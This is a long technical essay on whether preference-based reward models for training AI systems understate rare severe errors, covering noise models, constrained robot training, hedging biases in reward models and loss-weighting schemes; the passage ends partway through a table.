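Uncertainty about outcomes can create a trade-off within a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is, not just on the ranking of the three outcomes. In the triage example, correct advice is better than a needless visit, which is better than a missed emergency. If a needless visit has a harm of 1, that ranking holds whether a missed emergency has a harm of 20 or 2. At a 10% chance of an emergency, reassuring the patient has an average harm of 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, while sending them to hospital has an average harm of 0.9 in both. Hospital is therefore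 the better advice in the first case and reassurance in the second, even though the ranking of outcomes is the same.

### Whether consistent choices reveal strong preferences

The theorem treats each label as a fixed fact about the developer's preference, so a repeated comparison always gives the same result. Real judges are less consistent, and how often they change their minds can indicate how much the replies differ in value. People seldom hesitate between a good reply and a terrible one but often change their minds about two similar ones. Economists and psychologists build *random utility models* on this idea, such as the Bradley–Terry model. In these models, a person perceives each option's value with some noise, so a larger difference in value leads to fewer reversals.

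*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited number of comparisons between sequences of actions. If judges never make mistakes, the comparisons reveal only how the sequences rank. If judges make mistakes in exactly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the comparisons also reveal the sizes of the differences, so these judges are more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the precise pattern of mistakes and on having infinite data.

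*Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, points out that the form of the noise is an assumption, because nobody can observe it directly. The assumption matters most for lopsided comparisons. The table below converts shares into gaps under three forms of noise, each with the gap for a 73% share set to 1.

| Share of judges who prefer the reply | Bradley–Terry noise | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) noise |
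|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 359 |

For shares between 60% and 90%, the three columns are fairly similar. At 99.9%, the implied difference is 5 times as large as at 73% under one form of noise and 359 times as large under another. Severe errors that judges recognise produce shares in this higher range.

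Even if the Bradley–Terry form were exactly right, the preference shares for severe errors would be too extreme to measure. Suppose judges prefer a correctly spelled reply to a misspelled one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of one point. An error 50 times as bad would need a gap of 50 points, so judges would have to prefer the harmful reply only once in about $5\times10^{21}$ comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically compare a given pair only once. Human slips also limit the gap. If judges click the wrong button 1% of the time, no reply can win more than 99% of its comparisons, and no directly measured gap can exceed 4.6 points. For a severe error to count 50 times as much as a spelling mistake within that limit, judges would have to be almost indifferent to spelling, preferring the correct version only 52% of the time.

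People also differ in how consistently they choose the better of two options when the difference between the options is the same. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. When the bars differed by one step, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A Bradley–Terry model would estimate the same difference at 0.45 points from the first person's choices and 2.7 from the second's. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Judging angles is simpler than judging medical advice, but the experimenter had set the angles, so the true differences were known.

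Pooling preferences from people with different interests adds another problem, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*: the share of comparisons a reply wins can fail to show whether it is better on average. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B by one point, while A harms the other 10%, and everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A wins 65.9% of the comparisons if the harm is 5 points and 65.8% if it is 50 points. Yet the average value of A compared with B falls from +0.4 in the first case to −4.1 in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with a single prompt and two replies, two populations can have identical shares and different averages.

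The damage is limited if each person's values lie on a bounded scale, say from 0 to 1. Let $\eta$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences on that scale. Halpern and colleagues report that when $\eta$ is large, any method that sees one comparison per person can fall short of the best achievable average value by a factor of about $\eta/2$ in the worst case. If a spelling mistake lowers value by one-fiftieth of the scale and 73% of choices favour the correct spelling, $\eta$ is 50 and the factor is roughly 25. The worst-case factor for standard reward modelling is also finite, but it can be larger.

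Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems reduce several judges' choices to a majority vote before training. This discards the share of judges who preferred each response, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference become the same label.

### Adding up close comparisons

A developer can measure the gap between a perfect reply and a terrible one without comparing them directly. Suppose the developer places 24 replies of intermediate quality between them, so that each reply in the chain beats the next one 88% of the time. Each of the 25 links then has a gap of two points, for a total of 50. With 100 judges per link, the developer needs only 2,500 comparisons, and the standard error of the total is about 1.5 points. The chain avoids having to measure a share of one vote in $5\times10^{21}$, and it keeps the vote shares in the range where the form of the noise matters least.

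The method requires the gaps to add up. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by two, A must beat C by three. Xing proves that a single set of scores can reproduce the observed log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Equal attention to every pair guarantees this when there are no defaults, but unequal attention usually breaks it, which can make the fitted ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the best-fitting scores still rank B above A because B beats C by a much wider margin than it loses to A.

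In practice the gaps may come fairly close to adding up. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. This is encouraging for the chain method, but the votes rank whole models over many prompts, so they provide little evidence about single replies that contain a rare, serious error.

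Each link in a chain of comparisons measures how easily judges tell two neighbouring replies apart, and the total adds up these differences in noticeability. Twenty-five small improvements in style, each preferred by 88% of judges, also add up to 50 points, while a step from a safe dose to a fatal one adds only 0.4 if lay judges barely notice it. The total measures harm if noticeability grows in proportion to harm, but the comparisons alone can't show whether it does.

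Many severe errors also lack intermediate steps. A misplaced decimal point turns 1 mg into 10 mg. A developer could write replies recommending 2 mg or 3 mg, but an assistant may rarely produce them, so ordinary data will contain few. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores are harder to learn when the comparisons connect the replies poorly. The standard training formula uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects replies about the dose to replies about the cover letter. Comparing the totals of two separate chains is valid only if the judges' noise has the same scale for both prompts.

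### Learning from other prompts

A reward model is one network that scores replies to every prompt, so training it on one comparison also changes its scores for other replies. When a dataset compares a pair of replies only once, the preferred reply has won 100% of the time, and the formula applied to that pair alone gives an infinite gap between their scores. The actual gap is finite partly because the network scores similar pairs alike. Kaufmann and colleagues write that standard RLHF has to rely entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn the strength of preferences.

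Generalisation could help with hidden errors. If doctors label some comparisons of doses and lay judges label others, the network might learn from the doctors' labels what a dangerous dose looks like and give a lower score to any response that contains one. The network also starts out as a language model, trained on a lot of text about overdoses and less that treats spelling mistakes as serious. That earlier training may influence the scores where comparisons are sparse.

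But the examples the network generalises from have the same limitation as the rest of the data. If doctors reject a fatal dose and an outdated brand name equally consistently, training on their labels pushes the network to separate the two answers in each pair by the same amount. The network may separate them differently because of its background knowledge, but that difference doesn't come from the preferences. With enough repeated comparisons of each pair, a sufficiently flexible network that minimised the loss would separate the answers by the log-odds of the doctors' preferences.

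A reward model's accuracy also depends on which kinds of comparisons its training data covers. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested how often they ordered replies to general requests correctly. The two models trained on data that emphasised safety were right 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on the same kind of data as the test. By the team's measure, the safety datasets were less closely connected to the test comparisons. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a model trained mostly on everyday requests may likewise be less accurate when it scores replies to a rare emergency. The test measured only whether the models ordered replies correctly, which is easier than judging how much worse one reply is than another.

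Using one network for all prompts can even make a reward model rank replies in the wrong order. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank one reply below another even when every judge prefers the first. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same parameters, so many comparisons of other kinds can outweigh the unanimous one. Rare, severe errors are especially at risk of being misranked because few comparisons will involve them.

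### Comparisons between gambles

Ordinal feedback can reveal magnitudes if the options include risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic result in the 1940s. They considered a person who chooses between gambles, or *lotteries*, each of which gives certain outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
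- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

Such a person acts as if they gave every outcome a number and chose the gamble with the highest average. Their choices determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing the zero point or the unit doesn't affect ratios of differences, and how many times worse one error is than another is such a ratio. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to reward learning and show that preferences between gambles identify the total reward of each course of action, again except for the zero point and the unit.

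In the triage example, we can tell a judge the chance of an emergency and ask whether to reassure the patient or send them to hospital. A judge who minimises expected cost chooses hospital when the chance is above $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit, so each answer puts a bound on $k$.

| Stated chance of an emergency | Judge's choice | What it implies about the cost ratio |
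|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hospital | Above 9 |
| 2% | Reassure | Below 49 |
| 5% | Hospital | Above 19 |
| 4% | Reassure | Below 24 |

Four choices have narrowed the ratio to between 19 and 24, and nobody has had to put a number on how bad either error is. Each choice is recorded like ordinary preference data, with one winner and one loser. The ratio can be inferred because the prompts state probabilities, which ordinary prompts seldom do.

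A gamble can also compare mistakes on different prompts. Suppose one assistant makes a spelling mistake in every reply, and another spells perfectly but recommends a fatal dose in one reply out of 10,000. Someone who prefers the first assistant regards a fatal dose as more than 10,000 times as bad as a spelling mistake. Questions like this would distinguish the hospital from the publisher. They agree on the better reply to each prompt, but at some probability of a fatal dose they would choose different assistants.

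Real judges may not satisfy the axioms. Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify giving each reply a single score, although labellers violate almost all of its conditions. Their preferences change during labelling and can be circular when the options are complicated. Continuity is especially hard to satisfy when errors are severe. If someone would accept any number of spelling mistakes to avoid the slightest chance of a death, no finite ratio describes how much worse they consider the death. And a judge who cannot feel the difference between a chance of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 may give the same answer to both, which leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of ten. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as future work. For their own dataset, they asked annotators how much they would pay for the better reply.

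## Do trained reward models understate severe errors?

Even if comparisons carry too little information in theory about how severe an error is, a trained reward model might still score severe errors about right in practice. Checking this requires a task where the true severity of every mistake is known. It is seldom known in conversations with an assistant, but it is known in a simulator, because the programmers set the penalty for a collision.

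### Costs learned from comparisons

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks such as reaching a target while keeping the average cost of a run below a limit. In the navigation tasks, each collision added 1 to a run's cost. Instead of these costs, the learning algorithm received labels showing which of two runs was less costly and whether each run was safe (within the limit) or unsafe. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gave each run a learned cost, with zero standing for the limit, and the robot then trained to keep the average learned cost at or below zero.

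The true costs were *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few runs had much higher costs than the rest. One accident tends to lead to others because a robot that has hit an obstacle is often still near more of them. The costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model were distributed much more symmetrically. In a sample of 5,000 runs from one navigation task, the average true cost was above the limit, but the average learned cost was below it.

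For example, suppose the limit on average error severity is 20, and eight runs out of ten have a severity of 10 while the other two have a severity of 80. The true average is 24, which is over the limit. A model that scores the eight good runs correctly but gives the two bad ones a 30 still ranks the bad runs below the good ones and puts every run on the correct side of the limit, but its average is only 14.

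The table gives the true average cost of the trained robots' runs. The robots in the third column trained on the true costs, and those in the last column used a repair described below.

| Task | Limit | True costs | Bradley–Terry costs | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
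| Goal (navigation) | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button (navigation) | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The robots trained on Bradley–Terry costs exceeded the cost limit in five of the six tasks. In the running and walking tasks, the excess was smaller than the variation between training runs. The navigation results are clearer, with costs 20% to 35% over the limit. Even robots trained on the true costs slightly exceeded the limit in two of those tasks, so an excess of a few percent means little.

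A developer without the true costs could easily have missed the problem. On the Button task, the average learned cost was −0.5, within the learned limit of zero, while the true cost was 27% too high. Checking the cost model's accuracy, as is standard, wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the Bradley–Terry model was 82% accurate on this task and the repaired model 80%.

Li and colleagues generated their labels from the true costs without noise, so the labels gave the Bradley–Terry model little information about the sizes of the costs. Labels from less consistent human judges might carry more of this information, but the robot experiments did not test this.

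### The dead zone

The repair changes how training uses the safe and unsafe labels. The ordinary method treats each label as a comparison between the run, whose learned cost is $\hat C$, and an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. The predicted chance that the run is unsafe is then $\sigma(\hat C)$, and a run labelled unsafe adds $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ to the loss. This loss is small once $\hat C$ is well above zero, so training does little to raise the cost further.

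Li and colleagues subtract a margin, $\delta$, from the learned cost of unsafe runs:

$$\text{loss for an unsafe run} = -\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta).$$

An unsafe run's learned cost now has to exceed $\delta$, rather than zero, before the run counts as more likely unsafe than safe under the loss. The region between zero and $\delta$ is the *dead zone*. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes the cost up with a strength of 0.27, and a margin of $\delta = 1$ raises this to 0.50. The loss for safe runs stays the same, so only the costly side of the distribution stretches.

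The team proves that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost at every step of training. This corrects the average but adds no information about how bad any particular run was. A run slightly over the limit and a run at five times the limit get the same label, and if their learned costs are equal, the dead zone raises both equally.

The result therefore depends on choosing a good margin. Of the four values Li and colleagues tried, a margin of 1 worked best. Margins of 0 and 0.1 left the learned costs too low, and a margin of 2 distorted them and made the robots too cautious. The team could compare the learned costs with the true ones, which a developer usually can't do. The method also adjusts the margin automatically during the robot's training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. A developer can observe the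 labelled share, but it doesn't reflect how severe the violations are.

With the repair, the robots stayed within the limit on all six tasks but got less done. On the Push task, their reward was 3.2, compared with 4.1 for robots with Bradley–Terry costs and 4.8 for robots given the true costs.

Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using human judgements of which replies were more harmful. With another AI model as the judge, their method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on Bradley–Terry costs. A win rate measures only how often a method's replies win, so it can't show whether the worst replies became less harmful.

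### What a correct ranking guarantees

A reward model is still useful if it gets only the order of replies right. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all replies correctly, the exact solution of the RLHF objective has a higher average true reward than the starting model. That solution shifts probability from worse replies to better ones, whatever the size of the reward gaps between them.

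This is compatible with the robots' failures, because a model can improve on its starting point and still exceed a limit. If training reduces the average cost from 40 to 27, the theorem holds, but the model still exceeds a limit of 20. The ranking also has to follow the true average reward, which for advice with uncertain results already depends on how bad the worst outcome is.

### Smaller errors in score

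Training a reward model on graded preferences can give it more information about how much better one reply is than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a dataset in which annotators rated each comparison on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They trained one reward model on the grades and another only on which reply was preferred. They tested both on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with known winners. Whenever a model scored the losing reply higher, they recorded by how much.

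| | Trained on order alone | Trained on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking errors | 433 | 282 |
| Average size of an error | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest error | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The average misranking shrinks by 87%, from 3.827 points to 0.501, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the graded model makes its mistakes mainly on ambiguous cases, with low confidence. If so, training an assistant on its scores should be safer. When the starting model gives two replies equally often and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight of 1, a misranking of 3.827 points makes the trained assistant give the worse reply 46 times as often as the better one, compared with 1.7 times for a misranking of 0.501 points.

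But the two models may use different scales. The team compared raw score differences, and their method includes a penalty that keeps the graded model's scores small. They prove that without this penalty the scores can grow without limit. Dividing every score in the order-only model by about 7.6 would also shrink its average error from 3.827 to 0.501, without correcting a single ranking. If the developer also divided the penalty for drift by the same number, the trained assistant would be the same. The largest error is about five times the average in both models, which is what a change of scale would produce. A fairer comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between replies that the same model ranks correctly. Rescaling can't explain the fall in the number of errors from 433 to 282, because it doesn't change how a model ranks replies.

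Even on a common scale, a smaller scoring error does not necessarily mean less harm. RewardBench records which reply is better, but not how the worse one would affect a user. Measured by the score gap, a reward model that scores a fatal dose 0.4 points above a safe one makes a smaller error than a model that scores a dull poem five points above a lively one.

### Which errors damage training

Errors of the same size in the reward model can also have different effects on the assistant. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how reinforcement learning moves probability between replies. In their simplest case, where learning about one reply has no direct effect on the others, training pushes a reply up or down with a strength of

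$$\text{probability of the reply}\times(\text{its score}-\text{average score of the assistant's replies}).$$

Common replies with above-average scores therefore gain the most at first. Suppose the best reply scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8, and all others score −1. If the assistant initially gives the best reply 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average score is −0.62, and the push on the mediocre reply is about 18 times as strong as the push on the best one. Training can stay stuck on the mediocre reply for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave it a low score would help the assistant find the best reply sooner.

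| Error in the reward model | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad reply scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the assistant may learn the bad reply |
| A common bad reply gets a middling score | Harmful: training may stall on it |
| A reply gets a wrong score that is below the current average | Harmless, unless the reply is the best one |
| A reply that the assistant almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless |
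| A common mediocre reply gets a low score | Helpful |

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design *harm-aware ranking accuracy*. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if the winning reply scores higher than the losing one. The new measure also accepts a pair if the losing reply scores below the average of the assistant's own replies to that prompt, $\bar V(x)$:

$$r(x,y_l)<\max\{\,r(x,y_w),\ \bar V(x)\,\}.$$

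If the correct reply scores 0.5 and the wrong one scores 1, the result counts as an error under ordinary accuracy. It does not count as one under harm-aware accuracy if the average score is 2, because the wrong reply is below average and so is unlikely to become more common during training.

The team trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure better predicted how much the language models improved. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The team used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true reward, so ArmoRM's mistakes also affect the results.

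"Harm" here means harm to the progress of training, which for severe errors can differ greatly from harm to users. The proof that errors on rare replies are harmless shows that an assistant trained on the wrong scores ends up giving replies nearly the same probabilities as one trained on the right scores. By that standard, an assistant that gives a fatal dose in one reply out of 10,000 is nearly the same as one that does so in one out of a million. But if a fatal dose is 50,000 times as bad as a spelling mistake, the first does users as much harm as an assistant that makes five spelling mistakes in every reply, and 100 times as much harm as the second.

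### Confident wording

A confident error is more dangerous than a hedged one, so a reward model that accounts for the severity of errors should give a wrong answer a higher score when it comes with a warning. The human judgements used to train reward models may instead favour the confident version. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive replies were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors, and factual accuracy had too little influence on overall preference scores.

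*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same bias in reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues added a line to replies from RewardBench that stated either high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy of a reply over an otherwise identical low-confidence copy, even when the reply was the one that judges had rejected. One of these models was ArmoRM, which Shang and colleagues later used as their true reward.

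Leng and colleagues also found that assistants mostly stated high confidence after preference training, though they had used a wider range of confidence levels before it. To correct this, the researchers trained the reward model on extra comparisons that favored high confidence in replies judges had chosen and low confidence in replies they had rejected. For one model on school mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

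More recent reward models have a similar bias against hedging in words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one then leading a public ranking. It compared flat answers ("The answer is …") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"). A good reward model should rank a flat correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a flat wrong answer. The table shows how often each model ranked two of these pairs correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The second figure in each cell is the result after a repair.

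| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats flat wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 38% → 49% | 46% → 51% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% → 83% | 31% → 78% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% → 70% | 56% → 80% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% → 80% | 57% → 81% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (leading) | 2% → 47% | 46% → 73% |

Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models generally preferred wrong answers stated flatly to correct answers that were hedged. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged answer 63% of the time on one of the sets.

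On MMLU, the leading reward model preferred the version of an answer without a warning at least 97% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. An assistant trained on these scores would gain by dropping its warnings, however unsure it was. If confident errors do more harm than hedged ones, adding a warning should raise the assistant's score once it is unsure enough.

The repair edits the list of numbers that represents a reply just before the reward model scores it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and unhedged answers, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. Removing the component along that direction from every reply's list brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero and left average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. After the repair, the models tended to score unhedged answers higher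 on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The repair removes a penalty on caution, but it doesn't make the model treat a warning as more important for a doubtful dose than for a doubtful film title.

Reward models also overvalue vague wording. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favoured vague statements and jargon much more than people did. A vague reply makes few definite claims, but it also gives the user no warnings.

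Finished assistants make many confident errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was weak evidence of a mistake. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, someone who assumed the hedged one was wrong, and guessed when both or neither were hedged, would be correct about 56% of the time. Reward models are only one possible cause, since an assistant can also fail to hedge because it doesn't detect its mistake.

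Well-placed hedges change what people accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people accepted 59% of a set of wrong statements when none were hedged, but 34% when the experimenters hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, 13 out of 42 fell on correct statements. Acceptance dropped by 16 percentage points on hedged wrong statements and by 18 on correct statements, and neither change was statistically significant. Rewarding every hedge would therefore be a poor substitute for rewarding hedges on wrong statements.

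### Measuring severity directly

Of these researchers, only Li and colleagues could compare learned scores with the true severity of errors, and their severity values came from a simulator. The question sets that Fein and colleagues used have answer keys, but they count every wrong answer equally, whether it concerns a medicine or a monarch. Neither experiment establishes how much an assistant's reward model understates the severity of a dangerous reply.

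A direct test could use one medical question and several replies: three with doses 2, 10 and 100 times too high, and a correct one with a spelling mistake. Doctors would rate the harm of each error, and researchers would compare those ratings with the differences between the reward model's scores. They would also have to vary how easy the errors are to notice, since a model might penalise a hundredfold overdose only because it looks absurd. They could then train an assistant on the scores and measure how often it still gives each dangerous dose.

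## Does adding the size of the error to the preference data help?

A developer who has ratings of harm can add them to the training data, but the effect depends heavily on where they go in the formula. In the triage example, suppose the judges know how each case turned out. Reassurance wins 90% of the comparisons, so its best-fitting score is 2.2 points higher than the hospital reply's, even though the hospital reply has the lower expected cost. Some ways of using the cost ratio of 20 to correct this barely change the scores, while others reverse the advice.

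### Weights on pairs

The simplest idea is to give each pair a weight $w$ based on how serious its subject is, so that triage counts 20 times as much as cover letters. As before, let $p$ be the share of judges who prefer one reply and $g$ its lead in score. The slope of the average loss becomes $w(\sigma(g)-p)$, which is still zero when $g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The reassuring reply therefore stays 2.2 points ahead whether each triage record counts once or 20 times.

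Weighting pairs by the size of the error matters when the reward model can't fit all the preferences. Suppose a crude reward model can learn only how much to favour longer replies. On a dose prompt, 90% of judges prefer the longer reply, and on a cover-letter prompt, 90% prefer the shorter one. With equal weights, the two prompts cancel and the model learns no preference about length. If the dose prompt has a weight of 20 and the cover-letter prompt a weight of 1, the longer reply scores about 1.8 points higher on both prompts. The model then gets the dose right and the letter wrong, which is the less serious mistake. Weights also have an effect when training stops before the scores settle, because the scores of heavily weighted pairs have moved further by then.

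*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real comparisons. Annotators said whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the team weighted these comparisons 1, 2 and 3 respectively. They compared this weighting with training on order alone, training with a margin (explained below), and training a model to predict separate helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They also trained assistants with the matching versions of DPO and tested them on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where another AI model judges the answers.

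| Training method | Reward model's accuracy on RewardBench | DPO assistant's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Order alone | 91.5% | 52.8 |
| Margin of 1 to 3 | 91.5% | 52.6 |
| Pair weight of 1 to 3 | 92.7% | 52.9 |
| Predicting ratings | 93.0% | – |

The weights helped the reward model a little, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still uses them. The differences between the assistants' scores aren't meaningful, because the scores have margins of error of two to three points. On RewardBench's safety questions, which test whether a reward model correctly prefers refusing or complying, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.2%. But a weight of 3 is far below a cost ratio of 20, and the dataset left out unsafe content.

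Cleaning the grades could also hide severe errors. Each pair had up to five annotators, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades, then dropped the pairs with the widest remaining disagreement. Together, these steps raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. Suppose four annotators slightly prefer a fluent answer, and the fifth strongly prefers the other one because the fluent answer contains a dangerous dose. The cleaning removes the fifth grade, and the pair enters the training data as a slight preference for the dangerous answer.

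Some weights don't depend on how serious the error is. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) describes a version of DPO for programs that carry out medical calculations. This version gives more weight to pairs that the current model separates poorly, so a pair that the model already separates well gets less weight, however dangerous the error in it would be.

### Weights on the winner

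A weight that depends on which reply won does move the scores. Suppose a record counts $a$ times if the first reply won and $b$ times if the second did. The average loss is then $-a\,p\log\sigma(g)-b\,(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$, and setting its slope to zero gives

$$g^{*}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the triage example, reassurance wins in the records without an emergency, which count once, and hospital wins in the records with an emergency, which count 20 times. This weighting changes reassurance's lead to $2.2-3.0=-0.8$, so hospital is now ahead. The lead changes sign when the chance of an emergency is exactly 1/21, the cost threshold, because this is the same reweighting that Elkan derived for yes-or-no decisions.

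Under the same assumptions as before, the trained assistant now reassures 31% of these patients instead of 90%, and the average cost falls from 1.89 to 1.24. Sending everyone to hospital would give an average cost of 0.9, and the assistant gets closer to that as the penalty for drift decreases.

The same calculation works for an error that nearly everyone recognises. If 99% of judges reject a dangerous dose, and each record in which it loses counts 50 times, the gap grows from 4.6 points to 8.5. The assistant then gives the dangerous dose once for every 4,950 good answers instead of once for every 99. The error becomes 50 times rarer, which offsets the 50 times greater harm it does.

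Weighting votes by the size of the error only works if the labels don't already take the stakes into account. Suppose the judges do weigh the stakes, and 10% of them choose hospital over reassurance for a patient with a 1% chance of an emergency. Counting their votes 20 times puts hospital 0.8 points ahead, although its average loss is 0.99 and that of reassurance is 0.2. The developer has to know what the judges were comparing before choosing a weight.

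*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method with separate weights for good and bad replies. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses. In their experiments, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO needs only a label marking each reply as desirable or undesirable, so the data need not come in pairs. Let $u$ measure how far training has raised a reply's probability above a reference level, and let $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ be the weights for desirable and undesirable replies. In the notation of *SLIME* (2026), a desirable reply adds $\lambda_D(1-\sigma(u))$ to the training loss and an undesirable one adds $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$.

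If a share $p$ of users marks the same reply as desirable, and the reference level stays fixed, the average loss falls as $u$ rises only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

This has the same form as Chow's rule. When $\lambda_U$ is 20 times $\lambda_D$, training makes a reply more common only if more than 95% of users approve of it.

So KTO can represent a cost ratio, but it applies the same ratio to every bad reply, so a spelling mistake counts as much as recommending an overdose. *SLIME* presents the weights mainly as a way to cope with having far more examples of one kind than the other. KTO also makes smaller corrections for replies far from the reference level. A bad reply with $u=4$, which the assistant has already learned to favour strongly, gets about a fourteenth of the correction it would get at $u=0$. This matches prospect theory, in which people become less sensitive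 to further losses, but an assistant that has picked up a dangerous habit seems to need a larger correction.

### Margins and stated differences

A *margin* requires the winner to lead by more. The loss for one record becomes $-\log\sigma(g-m)$, where $g$ is the winner's lead and $m$ is the margin, which is larger for more serious errors. With a margin of 3, a lead of 5 points gives the same loss as a lead of 2 would without the margin. The dead zone in the robot experiments was a margin of this kind.

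Margins stretch the gap when the records agree about which reply is better, but they do very little when a serious outcome is rare and unpredictable. Suppose the developer adds a margin $m$ to the triage records in which the patient had an emergency. The slope of the average loss is then

$$-0.9\,\sigma(-g)+0.1\,\sigma(g+m).$$

The second term can't exceed 0.1, however large $m$ is, because the strength of a single record's push on the scores is at most 1. Even an infinite margin would only reduce reassurance's lead from 2.2 points to $\log 8$, or about 2.1, so nine mild records would still outweigh one severe record.

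The more radical option is to ask judges for the size of the gap instead of inferring it from wins and losses. If a judge states that one reply is better by an amount $d$, the developer can train the reward model to minimize $(g-d)^2$. The best-fitting gap is then the average of the stated amounts. In the triage example, judges would say that reassurance was better by 1 in nine cases out of ten and worse by 20 in the tenth. The average is $0.9-2=-1.1$, which equals the difference in expected cost between the two replies.

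| What the developer does with the cost ratio of 20 | Reassurance's lead over hospital |
|---|---|
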